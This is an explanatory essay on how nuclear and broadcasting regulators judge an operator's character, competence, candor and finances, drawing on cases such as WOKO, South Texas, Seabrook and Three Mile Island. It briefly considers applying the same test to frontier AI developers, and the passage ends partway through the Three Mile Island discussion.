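# Character, competence and integrity of the operator as conditions of a licence, and their application to frontier AI developers

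## Why some licences depend on who the operator is

A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Regulators often grant one after examining a thing, such as the drawings of a building or the trial results of a drug. In some fields, including nuclear power and broadcasting in the United States, the regulator must also judge whether the applicant is honest, has the staff and money it needs, and will follow the rules once it has the licence. American law calls these matters character, competence, candor and financial qualification, and calls the organisation that holds or seeks the licence the licensee. A newer question is whether governments should judge frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, in the same way. Most of the relevant experience comes from older industries.

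### Judging a design and judging its operator

The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* subchapter makes it unlawful to build, own or run a reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for nuclear safety. Traditionally, applicants first got a permit to build and later a licence to operate. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) concerned a company that had only the permit to build. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had let the company build a breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit, but not switch it on until the company had filed a final report on the hazards.

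A regulator can assess much of a reactor's safety without knowing who owns it. Calculation and testing can show, for example, whether the cooling system would survive an earthquake or the loss of a pump. The NRC can therefore approve a standard design once and let several companies build from it. But the regulator also needs to know whether a particular company will maintain the pump, train the crew, report a crack and shut the reactor down when doing so loses money. It has to judge this from the company's conduct, and the answer can change when the management does. That is one reason the Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to transfer a nuclear licence without the NRC's written consent, even indirectly by selling control of the company that holds it.

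A 1973 dispute over the Midland plant in Michigan concerned whether a regulator can judge an operator's plan without judging the operator. Consumers Power, the utility, had submitted a quality-assurance programme, a system of checks to catch bad construction work. The licensing board thought it had to decide only whether the programme would satisfy the regulations if the company carried it out. Intervenors (outside parties admitted to a licensing hearing to argue and give evidence) objected that the company's past quality work had been poor and that nobody could rely on it to follow the programme. The appeal board agreed. According to a staff memorandum by the NRC (1981), it reasoned that no programme carries itself out, and that success depends on "a willingness--indeed, desire" among the responsible officials to follow it to the letter.

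### The two statutory texts

Section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, now in the U.S. Code under *License applications*, requires applicants for nuclear licences to provide in writing whatever information the Commission finds necessary to decide "the technical and financial qualifications of the applicant, the character of the applicant", its citizenship, and any other qualification the Commission thinks appropriate. Applicants for power reactor licences must provide it under oath or affirmation. The Commission can require further written statements at any time before the licence expires, and can use them to decide whether to grant, modify or revoke it.

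The wording closely follows an older law, section 308(b) of the Communications Act of 1934, which governs applications to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for radio and television station licences. Applicants must set out the facts that the FCC prescribes about their "citizenship, character, and financial, technical, and other qualifications" to run the station. Like the NRC, the FCC may demand further statements during the term of the licence, although Congress dropped the requirement that they be made under oath in 1962. The two agencies use the answers to make different findings. The FCC must find that granting the licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a very broad legal standard, while the NRC must find adequate protection for public health and safety, and consistency with the national defence.

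Neither text defines character, and neither of the sentences quoted above contains the words competence or candor. Their meanings come from what the agencies have needed the words to do:

- Competence is the usual name for technical qualification in a broad sense: the staff, resources, organisation and management needed to operate safely.
- Character is an organisation's willingness and propensity to observe the regulator's safety rules, as shown by its conduct. At Midland, competence was the ability to write a good programme and character was the disposition to follow it.
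- Candor is giving the regulator complete and accurate information, including unfavourable facts it has not asked for. The duty follows from the power to demand written statements, which is worth little if the statements are unreliable.
- Financial qualification is evidence that the applicant can pay for safe operation and for closing down.

Character is the hardest of these conditions to define. In a 1957 case about admission to the California bar, the Supreme Court remarked that "good moral character" was so elastic a requirement that it could become "a dangerous instrument for arbitrary and discriminatory denial" of the right to practise law. The Yale law professor Ralph Brown, in *Character and Candor Requirements for FCC Licensees*, an article from the same decade, found that the FCC had never tried to define the word comprehensively. The cases he collected are not very consistent. In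 one, a court let the FCC hold the record of their edible-oil business against some would-be station owners. That record included condemned products, false advertising and breaches of wartime price controls. In another, a hotel operator in Biloxi, Mississippi, won a radio licence in 1947 although he openly ignored the state's prohibition law. By the time he applied for a television licence ten years later, the state was taxing the liquor it banned, and the FCC again saw no question of character.

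A trait or past act counts as part of an operator's character only if it has a nexus, or link, to the activity being licensed. For a reactor, the NRC staff counted truthfulness, reliability and a propensity to obey the Commission's regulations as traits with such a link. The staff wrote the memorandum for the South Texas case, in which the NRC worked out its fuller test. The oil traders had also misstated their business record to the FCC during the hearing, which is much more clearly relevant to a licensing agency than a price-control offence.

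### Why the regulator depends on the licensee

Regulators ask about the operator mainly because they can check only a sample of its work, after it is done. A utility designs the plant, supervises the contractors, runs the machinery and writes the records. In a passage that its staff quoted in 1981, the NRC described itself as "dependent upon all of its licensees for accurate and timely information". It said that its role was mainly to review and audit, because it lacked the resources to inspect everything, and that the licensees' own quality programmes had to do most of the inspection.

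Most of what the NRC knows about the welds, valves and training sessions it has not inspected comes from the licensee. A false entry in the licensee's records hides a defect and also gives the NRC less reason to believe every other entry. An agency may therefore care about a lie even when the truth would not have changed its decision. The Supreme Court accepted this point in *FCC v. WOKO* (1946). According to Brown, the general manager of the radio station WOKO had repeatedly concealed from the FCC that a CBS vice-president was the real owner of 24 per cent of the station's stock. The majority shareholders did not know. The FCC might well have accepted the vice-president as a shareholder had it known, and it had forgiven similar concealments by other stations. It still refused to renew WOKO's licence. The concealment was its only ground, and it would not hear evidence about how well the station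 had served its listeners.

The Court upheld the refusal. It held that "the fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed", because a useless deception can reveal a willingness to deceive just as well as a useful one. Justice Jackson conceded that the case was hard. The innocent shareholders lost the licence along with the manager who had misled the FCC. But the Court thought the FCC's earlier leniency might explain the severity of the refusal, because the FCC had compromised with deception and the deception had continued.

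False statements can show different things about the people who make them, and the law has several terms for them. Misrepresentation is a false statement made to a regulator with intent to deceive. Lack of candor is concealing, evading or omitting relevant facts with the same intent. Under nuclear law, the NRC may revoke a licence for a "material false statement", which does not require intent. In a 1976 case about the North Anna plant in Virginia, the NRC held that a statement is material if it naturally tends to influence the person who receives it, and that it can be legally false even if its author believed it. By contrast, in 1952 Congress allowed broadcasters' licences to be revoked for false statements only if they were "knowingly made".

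The strict nuclear rule is useful for making utilities check their paperwork before they send it. It is less useful for judging character, because careless and dishonest companies can commit the same violation. The NRC seems to have recognised this in practice. Virginia Electric and Power, which had made the false statements about North Anna, went before a licensing board the following year. The board acknowledged that the company had been slow to improve its management, but found that it had improved, and did not treat the past violations as grounds for refusing an operating licence.

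The dependence argument makes a strong case for examining an applicant's candor and whether it follows rules when no inspector is present, but it gives no particular reason to look into the applicant's other businesses or its owners' opinions. Brown complained that rivals for the same frequency brought far-fetched charges of old wrongdoing against each other, and that the FCC had begun asking about radical political associations.

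The rules on burden of proof determine who loses when the evidence is thin. In nuclear licensing, the applicant bears the ultimate burden. According to the NRC staff, a utility must show that it is both competent to develop adequate programmes and willing to carry them out. Intervenors do not have to prove that it is unfit. In broadcasting, an objector must first file specific facts, supported by an affidavit from someone with personal knowledge. If these raise no substantial question, the FCC can grant the application without a hearing. If there is a hearing, section 309(e) of the Communications Act puts the burden on the applicant, except that the FCC decides who bears it on issues the objector has raised.

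Placing the burden on the applicant makes sense because the applicant holds the records. If an outsider had to prove that a utility's maintenance logs were unreliable, the utility could win by withholding them. When the utility has to prove that they are reliable, withholding them counts against it. But an honest company may fail because it cannot prove a negative, and a regulator that wants to refuse a licence for other reasons can do so more easily. The broadcasters' filter gives some protection against that.

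### Financial qualification and the Seabrook plant

Financial qualification looks the easiest of the four conditions to apply, because it can be judged from figures in a company's accounts. The theory is that a company short of cash will put off maintenance, lose good staff and in the end leave a radioactive building that it cannot afford to dismantle. Regulators have never been sure how much the test adds to safety. In a comment on an NRC draft from 2015, George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center contrasted the NRC's direct checks on construction and operation with the "vague indirect effects" of a financial review. It questioned whether any such test at the licensing stage could make plants meaningfully safer.

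The NRC had similar doubts decades earlier. In 1982 it stopped reviewing the finances of electric utilities that applied for reactor licences. State commissions set these utilities' prices, and the NRC reasoned that the commissions would let them recover their costs. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, which opposed the Seabrook plant then under construction in New Hampshire, challenged the rule. In 1984 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the rule back to the agency because its published explanation did not adequately support it. Later that year the NRC restored the review for construction permits but kept the exemption for operating licences, on the theory that a utility with a working plant could charge its customers enough to run it safely.

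Seabrook then tested that theory about as severely as one plant could. The owners had abandoned one of the two planned reactors, and the cost had risen from under $1 billion for both to more than $6 billion for the one that remained. New Hampshire law barred the lead owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, from charging customers for a plant that was not yet in service. The reactor was finished but had no operating licence, so it earned nothing. In January 1988 the company became the first major American electric utility to file for bankruptcy since the Depression.

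Opponents asked the NRC to waive the exemption and examine the owners' finances. The NRC refused, but in late 1988 it responded to the bankruptcy by requiring the owners to show, before any low-power testing, that money would be available to decommission the plant (dismantle it and dispose of the radioactive parts) if a full licence never followed. It required this because even a short low-power test makes a reactor radioactive, and without a full licence there would be no electricity sales to pay for the clean-up. The owners met the condition, and testing began in 1989. In March 1990 the NRC granted the full-power licence while the lead owner was still in bankruptcy.

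The NRC could not know whether a bankrupt company would recover, so it required a fund instead, because it could check whether the money was there. It is hard to think of an equivalent for honesty, since no deposit makes a false maintenance record true. Seabrook has run since 1990 without a serious accident, which mildly supports the view that the financial review matters little. But it is only one plant, other owners shared the bills, and customers began paying once the power flowed.

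The exemption remained after the dispute ended, and the rest of the test has been getting less strict. The NRC's page *Financial Qualifications for Reactor Licensing* describes an earlier plan to amend the test because the industry saw it as an obstacle to licensing merchant plants, which sell power at market prices and have no state-approved rates. The commissioners rejected that plan and told the staff to address the subject in a new set of licensing rules called Part 53, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC published those rules on March 30, 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Part 53 is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the older routes, Parts 50 and 52, remain open.

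The financial test now depends on the licensing route. Under the older rules, an applicant that is not exempt must show that it has the funds to build and operate the plant, or reasonable assurance of getting them. Under Part 53, it need only "appear to be financially qualified" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Financial qualifications*). Like the older rules, Part 53 exempts electric utilities seeking a licence to operate. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to bring its financial requirements more generally into line with Part 53.

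A separate NRC proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would change even the fund requirement, letting some applicants with new kinds of reactor guarantee less for decommissioning than the current formula requires, based on a cost estimate for their own design. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. Both proposals are part of the rewrite of NRC regulations that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The phrase "the character of the applicant", however, is in the statute, which only Congress can change.

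### The same dependence in AI

A regulator of frontier AI would start from a weaker position than the NRC's. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments could see little of what went on inside AI development, and that most of what was visible came from private efforts. They proposed compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers, with licences for the riskiest activities if other approaches proved inadequate. An auditor with access to a finished model can try to make it misbehave, but much of what matters is not open to outside testing. The developer knows what its own tests found before release, which results it left out of the published account, what its staff warned about, and how its unreleased models behave. An auditor has no independent way to discover a test result that nobody disclosed. The regulator would have only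 the developer's word for such facts, and would need some basis for deciding how far to trust it.

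## South Texas: the test for a utility's competence and character

The NRC developed its fullest test of a licensee's competence and character in a long dispute over two reactors near Bay City, Texas. Houston Lighting and Power led the project for itself, a second utility and the cities of Austin and San Antonio. In 1973 it hired the Houston construction firm Brown & Root to design and build the plant and manage the project. Brown & Root also ran the quality programme meant to catch its own mistakes, as the NRC staff's lawyer Gutierrez explained in *NRC Staff's Proposed Opinion, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (1982). Both companies lacked experience of nuclear construction. The NRC authorised the work in December 1975, and the owners applied for operating licences in 1978, when the plant was still years from completion.

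### The record by 1980

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) carried out more than seventy inspections and investigations of the project over about six years and issued more than forty notices, according to its *Decision* (1985). An earlier ruling in the case (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1984) lists 67 inspections that the NRC began itself and 11 investigations that it opened after allegations from workers or outsiders. Together they led to 33 findings of noncompliance with NRC requirements. None was in the most serious class, for safety systems that had lost their function. Thirty were in the middle class, for systems that were impaired but still worked, and 18 of those resulted from workers not following the proper procedures.

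The company fixed each problem when the NRC cited it, and NRC inspectors approved the repairs, but the same kinds of problem came back. Workers also kept reporting that construction crews were harassing Brown & Root's quality inspectors, whose job was to reject bad work. One NRC inspector with more than thirty years in the field had never seen so much friction between quality inspectors and builders.

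On November 2, 1979, a group of workers brought such complaints to the NRC's resident inspector. The NRC sent an investigator and five inspectors, who spent about three months on the case and interviewed more than 100 people. They found 22 noncompliances, including poorly placed concrete, faulty welding checks and ineffective audits. They also confirmed several of the harassment allegations. Some of the project's own inspectors had come to find it easier to approve poor work than to face a confrontation. But NRC witnesses later testified that the harassment was mostly tension and verbal abuse, that they had found no significant case of an inspector failing to do the job, and that the completed structures had no irreparable defects.

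In April 1980 the NRC proposed a penalty of $100,000. It calculated that the breaches warranted $372,000, but the law capped the amount. It also ordered the company to show cause why safety-related construction should not stop. The company admitted nearly all the findings, paid the penalty and began to reorganise.

### Broken promises as "deviations"

The other eight notices from the years before the special investigation were for what the NRC called deviations. A deviation was a failure to carry out a control or procedure that the licensee had promised the NRC but that no regulation required. In one of the eight cases, somebody had added an entry to a quality record without noting who made it.

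The NRC did not class a deviation as a noncompliance, but it recorded deviations as part of the licensee's history. In 1980 the commissioners included a deviation, alongside the legal breaches and the harassment, in their list of events that bore on the company's "basic competence and character". The licensing board later considered deviations together with noncompliances when it judged how the company had responded to trouble. Failure to keep a promise could therefore count as evidence of character even when the licensee had broken no rule.

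### Three questions for the licensing board

Two citizens' groups had intervened in the licensing case, and both asked for a hearing on the show-cause order. In September 1980 the commissioners refused, but told the licensing board handling the application to decide early and separately whether it should refuse the licence because of the company's record. They were especially worried that the company had left too much to Brown & Root and had not kept itself informed. They wrote that either "abdication of responsibility or abdication of knowledge" could on its own be sufficient ground for refusal.

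The board turned this instruction into a list of issues, of which three concerned the company's fitness:

- Issue A asked whether the record alone, ignoring everything the company had done to put things right, showed that it lacked the competence or character to hold a licence.
- Issue B asked whether its remediation was sufficient to give assurance that it now had both.
- Issue C asked whether, given this history and its plans for running the plant, there was reasonable assurance that it would operate safely.

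The remaining issues concerned the quality programmes and the soundness of what Brown & Root had already built. Hearings ran intermittently from May 1981 to June 1982.

### Competence, character and the nexus

The company and the NRC staff both argued that character and competence were too closely linked to judge separately. The board disagreed, relying on the Midland ruling of 1973, in which the appeal board had treated "managerial attitude" as no less significant than technical qualifications. The South Texas board defined competence as whether an applicant had the necessary skill, and character as how likely the applicant was to use that skill to meet the NRC's standards. It would refuse an applicant that lacked either.

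South Texas shows why the Midland point matters. A regulator that had read only the written quality programmes of Houston Lighting and Power and its contractors would have found nothing wrong. Every witness who discussed those programmes thought they had met the regulations both before and after 1980.

To judge competence, the board considered whether the staff and managers had enough expertise and experience, whether the organisation let them use it, and whether its procedures required them to. These matters are fairly objective. Character was harder to judge, and the board limited its inquiry with the nexus requirement, under which it considered a trait only if it was relevant to building or running a nuclear plant.

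It took this limit from *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), a Supreme Court case about admission to the legal profession. New Mexico had refused to let Rudolph Schware take its bar examination because of his old arrests, use of aliases and former membership of the Communist Party. The Court ruled for Schware. The NRC staff explained to the South Texas board that, under this case, any trait a state demands must have a rational connection to the activity it licenses. A state may require lawyers to be honest, for example, because honesty bears on legal practice.

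One of the intervenors, Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, proposed a broader approach in which the board would score the company on foresight, judgment, perception, resolve, integrity and values. The board replied that this would only replace one vague label with six. It pointed out that the group had used the abilities of a single manager as evidence on four of the six traits.

Instead, the board examined conduct, and inferred character from it. It looked at three things in particular:

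- the company's record of compliance with NRC regulations;
- its response when it or the NRC found a violation;
- and, "most importantly", its candor with the NRC, the board and the other parties, including whether it had made material false statements.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board reviewed this test in February 1985 and found no fault with it. The appeal board did not review how the licensing board had applied the test to the company, because the hearings were not yet complete.

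The test is modest, which is a strength because an intervenor and a utility can both produce evidence about whether a manager reported a cracked weld. They could hardly do that about whether a corporation has "resolve". But the test gives a board no standard for deciding how many violations are too many, or how far good candor can make up for a bad compliance record.

### How the board applied the test

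Houston Lighting and Power did best on candor. The NRC had alleged that the company's safety analysis report contained false statements about how the builders had placed and tested the soil packed around the foundations. The board found that most of these statements had been accurate when the company wrote them, and that the company had not known of the discrepancies in the rest. Lack of intent is no defence to a charge of making a material false statement, but the board held that it matters to character. The NRC's own witnesses also impressed the board, including the resident inspector, who called the company "probably the most open licensee that I've ever dealt with".

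The board acknowledged that the company's compliance record was poor and blamed inexperience. For example, the company had expected Brown & Root to finish about half of the engineering by the time the NRC issued the construction permits, but Brown & Root had finished only 8 or 9 per cent. Managers received plenty of information but did not understand what it meant. The board treated this as a defect of competence. Under character, it gave the company credit for trying to fix problems, even where the attempts failed.

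The company's largest step was to dismiss Brown & Root, which it announced in September 1981. It brought in Bechtel and Ebasco, two firms with long nuclear experience. The NRC staff described the dismissal as "the most extreme corrective action possible", and one staff witness saw it as evidence of good character. That inference looks weak, because the board noted that the contractor's slow engineering had led to the change and that the company had not dismissed Brown & Root expressly to improve quality assurance.

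In March 1984, the board found no basis for concluding that the company's competence or character ruled out a licence. The board had set Issue A to exclude remediation, yet it said that it could not fairly assess competence without counting the experienced people the company had since hired. It conceded that without the changes there would have been a serious deficiency, possibly enough to justify refusal. On character, it said that if the company's slowness to act did reveal a defect, the later corrective steps counterbalanced it. The case therefore never produced a clear ruling on whether the company's earlier record alone would have been disqualifying.

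The board's answers on remediation and safe operation were provisional. Bechtel and Ebasco had taken over so recently that the board could judge them only by their work elsewhere, and it ordered the NRC staff to report on their performance at South Texas. An NRC review of the year to June 1981 had still found reports of harassment. The company had never operated a nuclear plant, but its preparations and the qualifications of its new staff gave the board reasonable assurance that it would run this one safely.

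### Whether remediation should erase the record

Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power appealed. The *Brief on Appeal from Partial Initial Decision* by Sinkin, Jordan and colleagues (1984) argued that later repairs should not rescue an applicant whose past conduct was bad enough. The argument rested partly on what the commissioners had meant in their 1980 order. They already had the company's promises of reform when they wrote it, but they still directed the board to the project's history and called abdication an "independent and sufficient" ground for refusal. The group reasoned that a ground is not independent if an applicant can cancel it by doing better afterwards.

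The group had also told the licensing board that a company can acquire competence by hiring, but that character is much less changeable and may not change at all, so past behaviour is the best guide to it. On appeal, the group disputed that inexperience explained the problems. The company's key people had been in their posts for years when the NRC uncovered them, and several of those responsible were still there. Inexperience might explain badly placed concrete, but it less obviously explains why managers did not stop construction workers from threatening inspectors.

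The appeal board rejected the appeal on this point. The commissioners had said only that abdication *could* justify refusal. They had also written that "decisions about licenses are predictive in nature". A board has to estimate whether the applicant will follow the rules in future, and the applicant's conduct since the violations bears on that estimate. The appeal board added that NRC regulations require builders to report significant defects as they find them, which presupposes that applicants will make mistakes and correct them. In an earlier case about the Byron plant in Illinois, it had held that quality failings justify refusal only if nobody can correct them or otherwise show that the plant is sound.

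The intervenor had cited a broadcasting case in which the FCC refused to renew a radio licence after persistent violations. The appeal board answered that the FCC had looked at that station's reforms and found them to be "window dressing". An applicant therefore has to show that its remediation is real. The licensing board had also said that some defects might be impossible to correct without a radical change in who controls the company, and it gave deliberate dishonesty that management condones as a possible example. Whether replacing people can cure such a defect became the central question at Three Mile Island.

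The appeal board was probably right that the decision was meant to be predictive. The licensing board had said that its role was not to punish, and the NRC had already fined the company. But that does not settle how much recent good behaviour is worth as evidence. Houston Lighting and Power reformed while it was at risk of losing its licence, when even a company with little commitment to safety would have had strong reasons to reform. Its conduct before the NRC intervened may be better evidence of how it would behave once that risk had passed.

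The intervenor was in a weak position to press this. In its proposed findings, it said almost nothing specific about the company's corrective measures, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensing board complained that it was "left in the dark" about why the group thought them inadequate. Neither citizens' group called a witness. Sinkin and colleagues described 44 days of hearings, hundreds of hours of preparation and serious harm to their members' careers and health. The company bore the legal burden of proof, but almost all the testimony about its character came from its own witnesses or NRC staff.

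The other group, Citizens for Equitable Utilities, had wanted the plant made safe more than it wanted the licence refused. It withdrew in June 1982, after Brown & Root had left the project and the company had offered the group's representative a place in an annual independent audit of the quality programme. The board counted that offer in favour of the company's character.

### The Quadrex report and the licence

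The board had one reservation, about the company's candor. In early 1981, soon after hiring an experienced nuclear manager, the company had commissioned the consultants Quadrex to review Brown & Root's engineering. According to The Texas Observer's *The STNP Record* (1983), Quadrex found the design full of mistakes, some of which affected safety. An exhibit list filed by Houston Lighting & Power (1985) includes a manager's notes from an April 13, 1981, meeting about the preliminary review. The hearings on the company's character began a month after that meeting.

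Quadrex finished the report in May, but the company did not tell the board about it until September 28, four days after announcing Brown & Root's dismissal. For about four months, the board was considering the company's openness without knowing that the company held a damaging report on its main contractor. The company did report some of the contents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose transcript of a later hearing refers to three items the company had reported. But candor also requires disclosing unfavourable facts that the regulator has not asked for, and a report on the contractor's engineering was plainly relevant to a hearing about how well the company supervised that contractor.

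The 1984 decision left this matter for a second phase of hearings and made its findings on character subject to the result. In June and August 1986, the board found that the owners had adequate managerial character and competence, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1986). The board probably did not conclude that management had deliberately hidden the report, since it had said that deliberate concealment might be an incurable defect. The FCC had refused to renew WOKO's licence for concealment alone, but in that case the intent to deceive was clear.

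The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Facility Operating License* (1987) for the first reactor cites the 1984 decision and both 1986 decisions as its basis. It limited the reactor to 5 per cent of full power until the commissioners approved more. Its formal findings include that the company is technically qualified and that there is reasonable assurance the company will comply with the regulations, but they do not mention character by name. The board had treated character as part of that assurance, because there is no good reason to expect compliance from a company that lacks the will to follow the rules.

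By 1993 the company held operating licences for both reactors. That November, Houston Lighting & Power (1993) answered an NRC demand for information about alleged violations of the rule protecting nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. The NRC sent a separate demand to the head of the company's nuclear security department. These were allegations, made more than a decade after the harassment at the construction site, and they are weak evidence about the company as a whole. But they fit the intervenor's prediction better than the board's explanation that the company had been inexperienced.

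## Three Mile Island Unit 1: whether a company can recover its integrity

The South Texas board could attribute most of its applicant's failures to inexperience, but the NRC could not do so for Metropolitan Edison, the Pennsylvania utility that ran the two reactors at Three Mile Island. Its managers had made untrue statements to the NRC, and a court convicted the company of crimes while the NRC was still considering its case. The commissioners had to decide whether a licensee with that record could become trustworthy again, and whether replacing its managers was enough.

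### Why the undamaged reactor stayed shut

On March 28, 1979, part of the core of Unit 2 melted in the worst accident at an American commercial reactor. The adjacent Unit 1 was undamaged. The company had shut it down for refuelling in February, and in July the NRC ordered it to stay shut. An agency must normally offer a licensee a hearing before it restricts a licence, but the commissioners used an exception for public safety because they lacked "requisite reasonable assurance" that the company could run Unit 1 safely. They expected a licensing board to rule in just under a year.

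The commissioners asked the board about the company's managerial capability and resources but did not explicitly mention honesty. In 1980 they conceded that they had no standards for judging how a utility manages a reactor, and told the board to use its own judgment. The inquiry into technical capability became one about integrity as new facts came out, according to a 1984 decision by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's appeal board. The appeal board treated "management integrity" as another name for the "character" that the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC consider. Congressional records did not explain what the Act meant by character, so the appeal board looked up both words in *Webster's* dictionary and *Roget's Thesaurus*. The thesaurus lists both as synonyms for probity and virtue.

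The hearings kept reopening. In the summer of 1981 the licensing board was about to approve the company's management when the NRC staff told it that reactor operators had cheated in their licence examinations. Meanwhile, Metropolitan Edison's parent company, General Public Utilities (GPU), was suing the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, over the accident. The trial produced thousands of pages of evidence about how the plant had been run, and in April 1983 the staff told the commissioners that it would have to reconsider its favourable view of the company's integrity.

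By May 1985 the proceeding had taken more than 155 hearing days and involved thirteen parties. The hearings covered equipment and emergency planning as well as integrity. Integrity questions and physical damage to the plant both caused delay. In 1981 a corrosive chemical got into Unit 1's cooling water and badly damaged its steam generators, which took years to repair.

### The falsified leak tests

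The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *TMI-1 Restart*, a staff report of July 1984, counted four matters against Metropolitan Edison. The first concerned a routine leak test at Unit 2 in the months before the accident. Coolant circulates through a reactor under pressure, and a small unexplained leak can be an early sign of a failing pipe. The plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, therefore limited leakage from unidentified sources to one gallon a minute. If a test showed more and the operators could not reduce the leak to the limit within four hours, they had to shut the reactor down.

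In the test, operators measured how much coolant the system held at the start and end of a set period, adjusted for any water they had added or removed, and counted the unexplained loss as leakage. The result depended heavily on the level in the makeup tank, which supplies replacement water.

An operator could falsify the result by adding water to the tank during the test and leaving it out of the calculation to hide the loss. Adding hydrogen could also hide the loss, because a flaw in the level gauge's piping meant the gas could make the tank appear to hold more water than it did. More simply, operators could throw away a failed test and run another, and crews sometimes ran several on one shift.

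Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, told the NRC about these practices in May 1979. The staff later confirmed that some operators had added water or hydrogen to get acceptable results. Passing became harder as leakage through the valves at the top of the system grew. The staff also found that the test was badly designed and often gave absurd answers, and that managers knew of some of the errors and did not correct them in time. These operators were therefore cheating on a test they did not trust, under what the staff called indirect pressure from management or from their own wish for a good result.

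The staff also examined 645 leak tests from Unit 1 over the year before the accident. In 38 of them, operators had added water or hydrogen, or made a similar change, that the calculation did not account for. Only three of those tests would otherwise have failed. Operators also threw away results they thought invalid, but the staff found no conclusive evidence of deliberate falsification and no motive for it, since Unit 1 had no real leakage problem to hide.

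The NRC began its own investigation in March 1980 and suspended it a month later, when it passed the case to the Department of Justice. In November 1983 a federal grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison on eleven counts. The company settled in February 1984, pleading guilty to one count of failing to maintain an accurate and meaningful procedure for the test, and no contest to six others, including counts of manipulating the results. A plea of no contest accepts conviction without admitting guilt. The prosecutors dropped the remaining four counts.

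At sentencing, the prosecutor said the evidence did not show that any director or officer of GPU's new nuclear subsidiary had taken part in the falsification, condoned it or known of it. The NRC asked the court for the grand jury's evidence, and the court refused. The commissioners relied on the prosecutor's statement, although neither they nor the public could check it.

### Cheating, a false certificate and a misleading reply

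The second matter was training. In 1975 and 1976 several holders of operator's licences, including the station manager and the managers of both units, missed lectures or control-room hours required to keep their licences. After the accident the NRC ordered every operator at Unit 1 to retrain and take a new examination. Some cheated on it in April 1981, and investigators also found cheating on the company's own tests. This was serious because poorly trained operators had helped to cause the accident.

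The special master who heard the evidence on cheating concluded that senior managers had neither known of nor encouraged it, but were responsible for the staff's contempt for the examinations. The licensing board gave a less personal explanation, that nobody had clearly been in charge of training and that the company had not applied quality checks to its own tests. The board imposed conditions, including surprise audits and routine sampling of answers for signs of copying.

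The third matter was a false certificate. In July 1979 James Floyd, the supervisor of operations at Unit 2, handed in an examination that was partly in another operator's handwriting. The station manager, Gary Miller, reported this to a vice-president, John Herbein, who told him to clear the next letter to the NRC with the company's lawyers. In his note to the lawyers, Miller mentioned the "handwriting problem" and said the draft letter did not refer to that part of the examination. On August 3 the company certified to the NRC that Floyd had completed his retraining. Five days later Miller recommended suspending Floyd. The company did not tell the NRC about the cheating until 1981, after the agency had begun to investigate other cases.

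The fourth matter was the company's reply, in December 1979, to the NRC's notice of violations connected with the accident. During the accident a relief valve had stuck open and let coolant escape. High temperatures in the pipe beyond that valve were a warning sign, but they had been common for so long that operators had stopped reacting to them. The company denied that operators had stopped reacting, although its own operators had said they had. It also denied breaking the procedure for a leaking relief valve, saying it had determined before the accident that a different valve was leaking. The NRC staff found that nobody had known which valve was leaking.

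Finally, the company argued that closing off the emergency water supply during tests had not broken the technical specifications. Its own accident review had called the practice a clear violation of their intent. GPU's president, Herman Dieckamp, read the reply before it went out. He later said he had thought this argument "kind of thin", but he did not intervene.

The staff judged the certificate and the reply "graver still" than the leak tests and the examination cheating, because they indicated that the company could not or would not be candid with the NRC. The certificate deserves more weight than the reply because Miller and Herbein knew about the handwriting when they discussed the letter, whereas parts of the reply were legal arguments about ambiguous wording. Companies defending themselves against penalties often make thin arguments, but the reply's statements about the operators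 and the valve were claims of fact, and the company's own files contained evidence against them.

### The staff's standard in 1984

The staff set out a legal standard for deciding what these four matters meant for the licence. They based it on nuclear cases and older cases about broadcasters and trucking companies, and it went further than the South Texas board's three-part test of compliance, response and candor.

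The staff would decide on the totality of the circumstances. In general, no single act would disqualify a company, and the staff had to consider a bad record together with whatever the company had done about it. Even criminal misconduct might not be decisive. The staff cited FCC decisions from the 1960s that let the long and meritorious broadcasting records of Westinghouse and General Electric outweigh their crimes.

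The standard also separated individual character from corporate character. A company acts only through people and is legally responsible for its employees' violations. But the staff, following the South Texas board, held that misconduct by one or several employees does not by itself show that the organisation lacks character. Only a small group of people has enough responsibility that their conduct counts as the company's own. The regulator therefore has to ask how senior the wrongdoers were, how often and how seriously they broke the rules, and what the company did when it found out.

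A company could therefore repair its character by removing people. The staff wrote that dismissing the person responsible "may leave corporate character intact", and that a company's willingness to remove top officials counts in its favour.

The staff allowed for conduct so bad that an applicant could never overcome it, such as "willful deception of the agency on a grand scale" or corruption. Its examples were a radio station whose manager had submitted 139 spurious documents to the FCC, and an applicant for a television channel that had tried to corruptly influence a hearing official. But it observed that those cases had depended on particular individuals and added, without citing a case in support, "Assumedly, personnel changes can always cure defects in corporate character." If that is right, the exception hardly applies to a large company, which can always find new managers.

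The staff then applied the standard to Metropolitan Edison. It conceded that if it had known of the whole pattern during the original hearings, it would probably have concluded that the company had not given reasonable assurance of safety. The staff had supported the company at those hearings, and the licensing board had ruled in its favour in 1981.

By 1984, however, the staff was judging a different licensee. On January 1, 1982, GPU had moved its reactors into a new subsidiary, GPU Nuclear. The staff held the new company responsible for the four old matters, and added two of its own:

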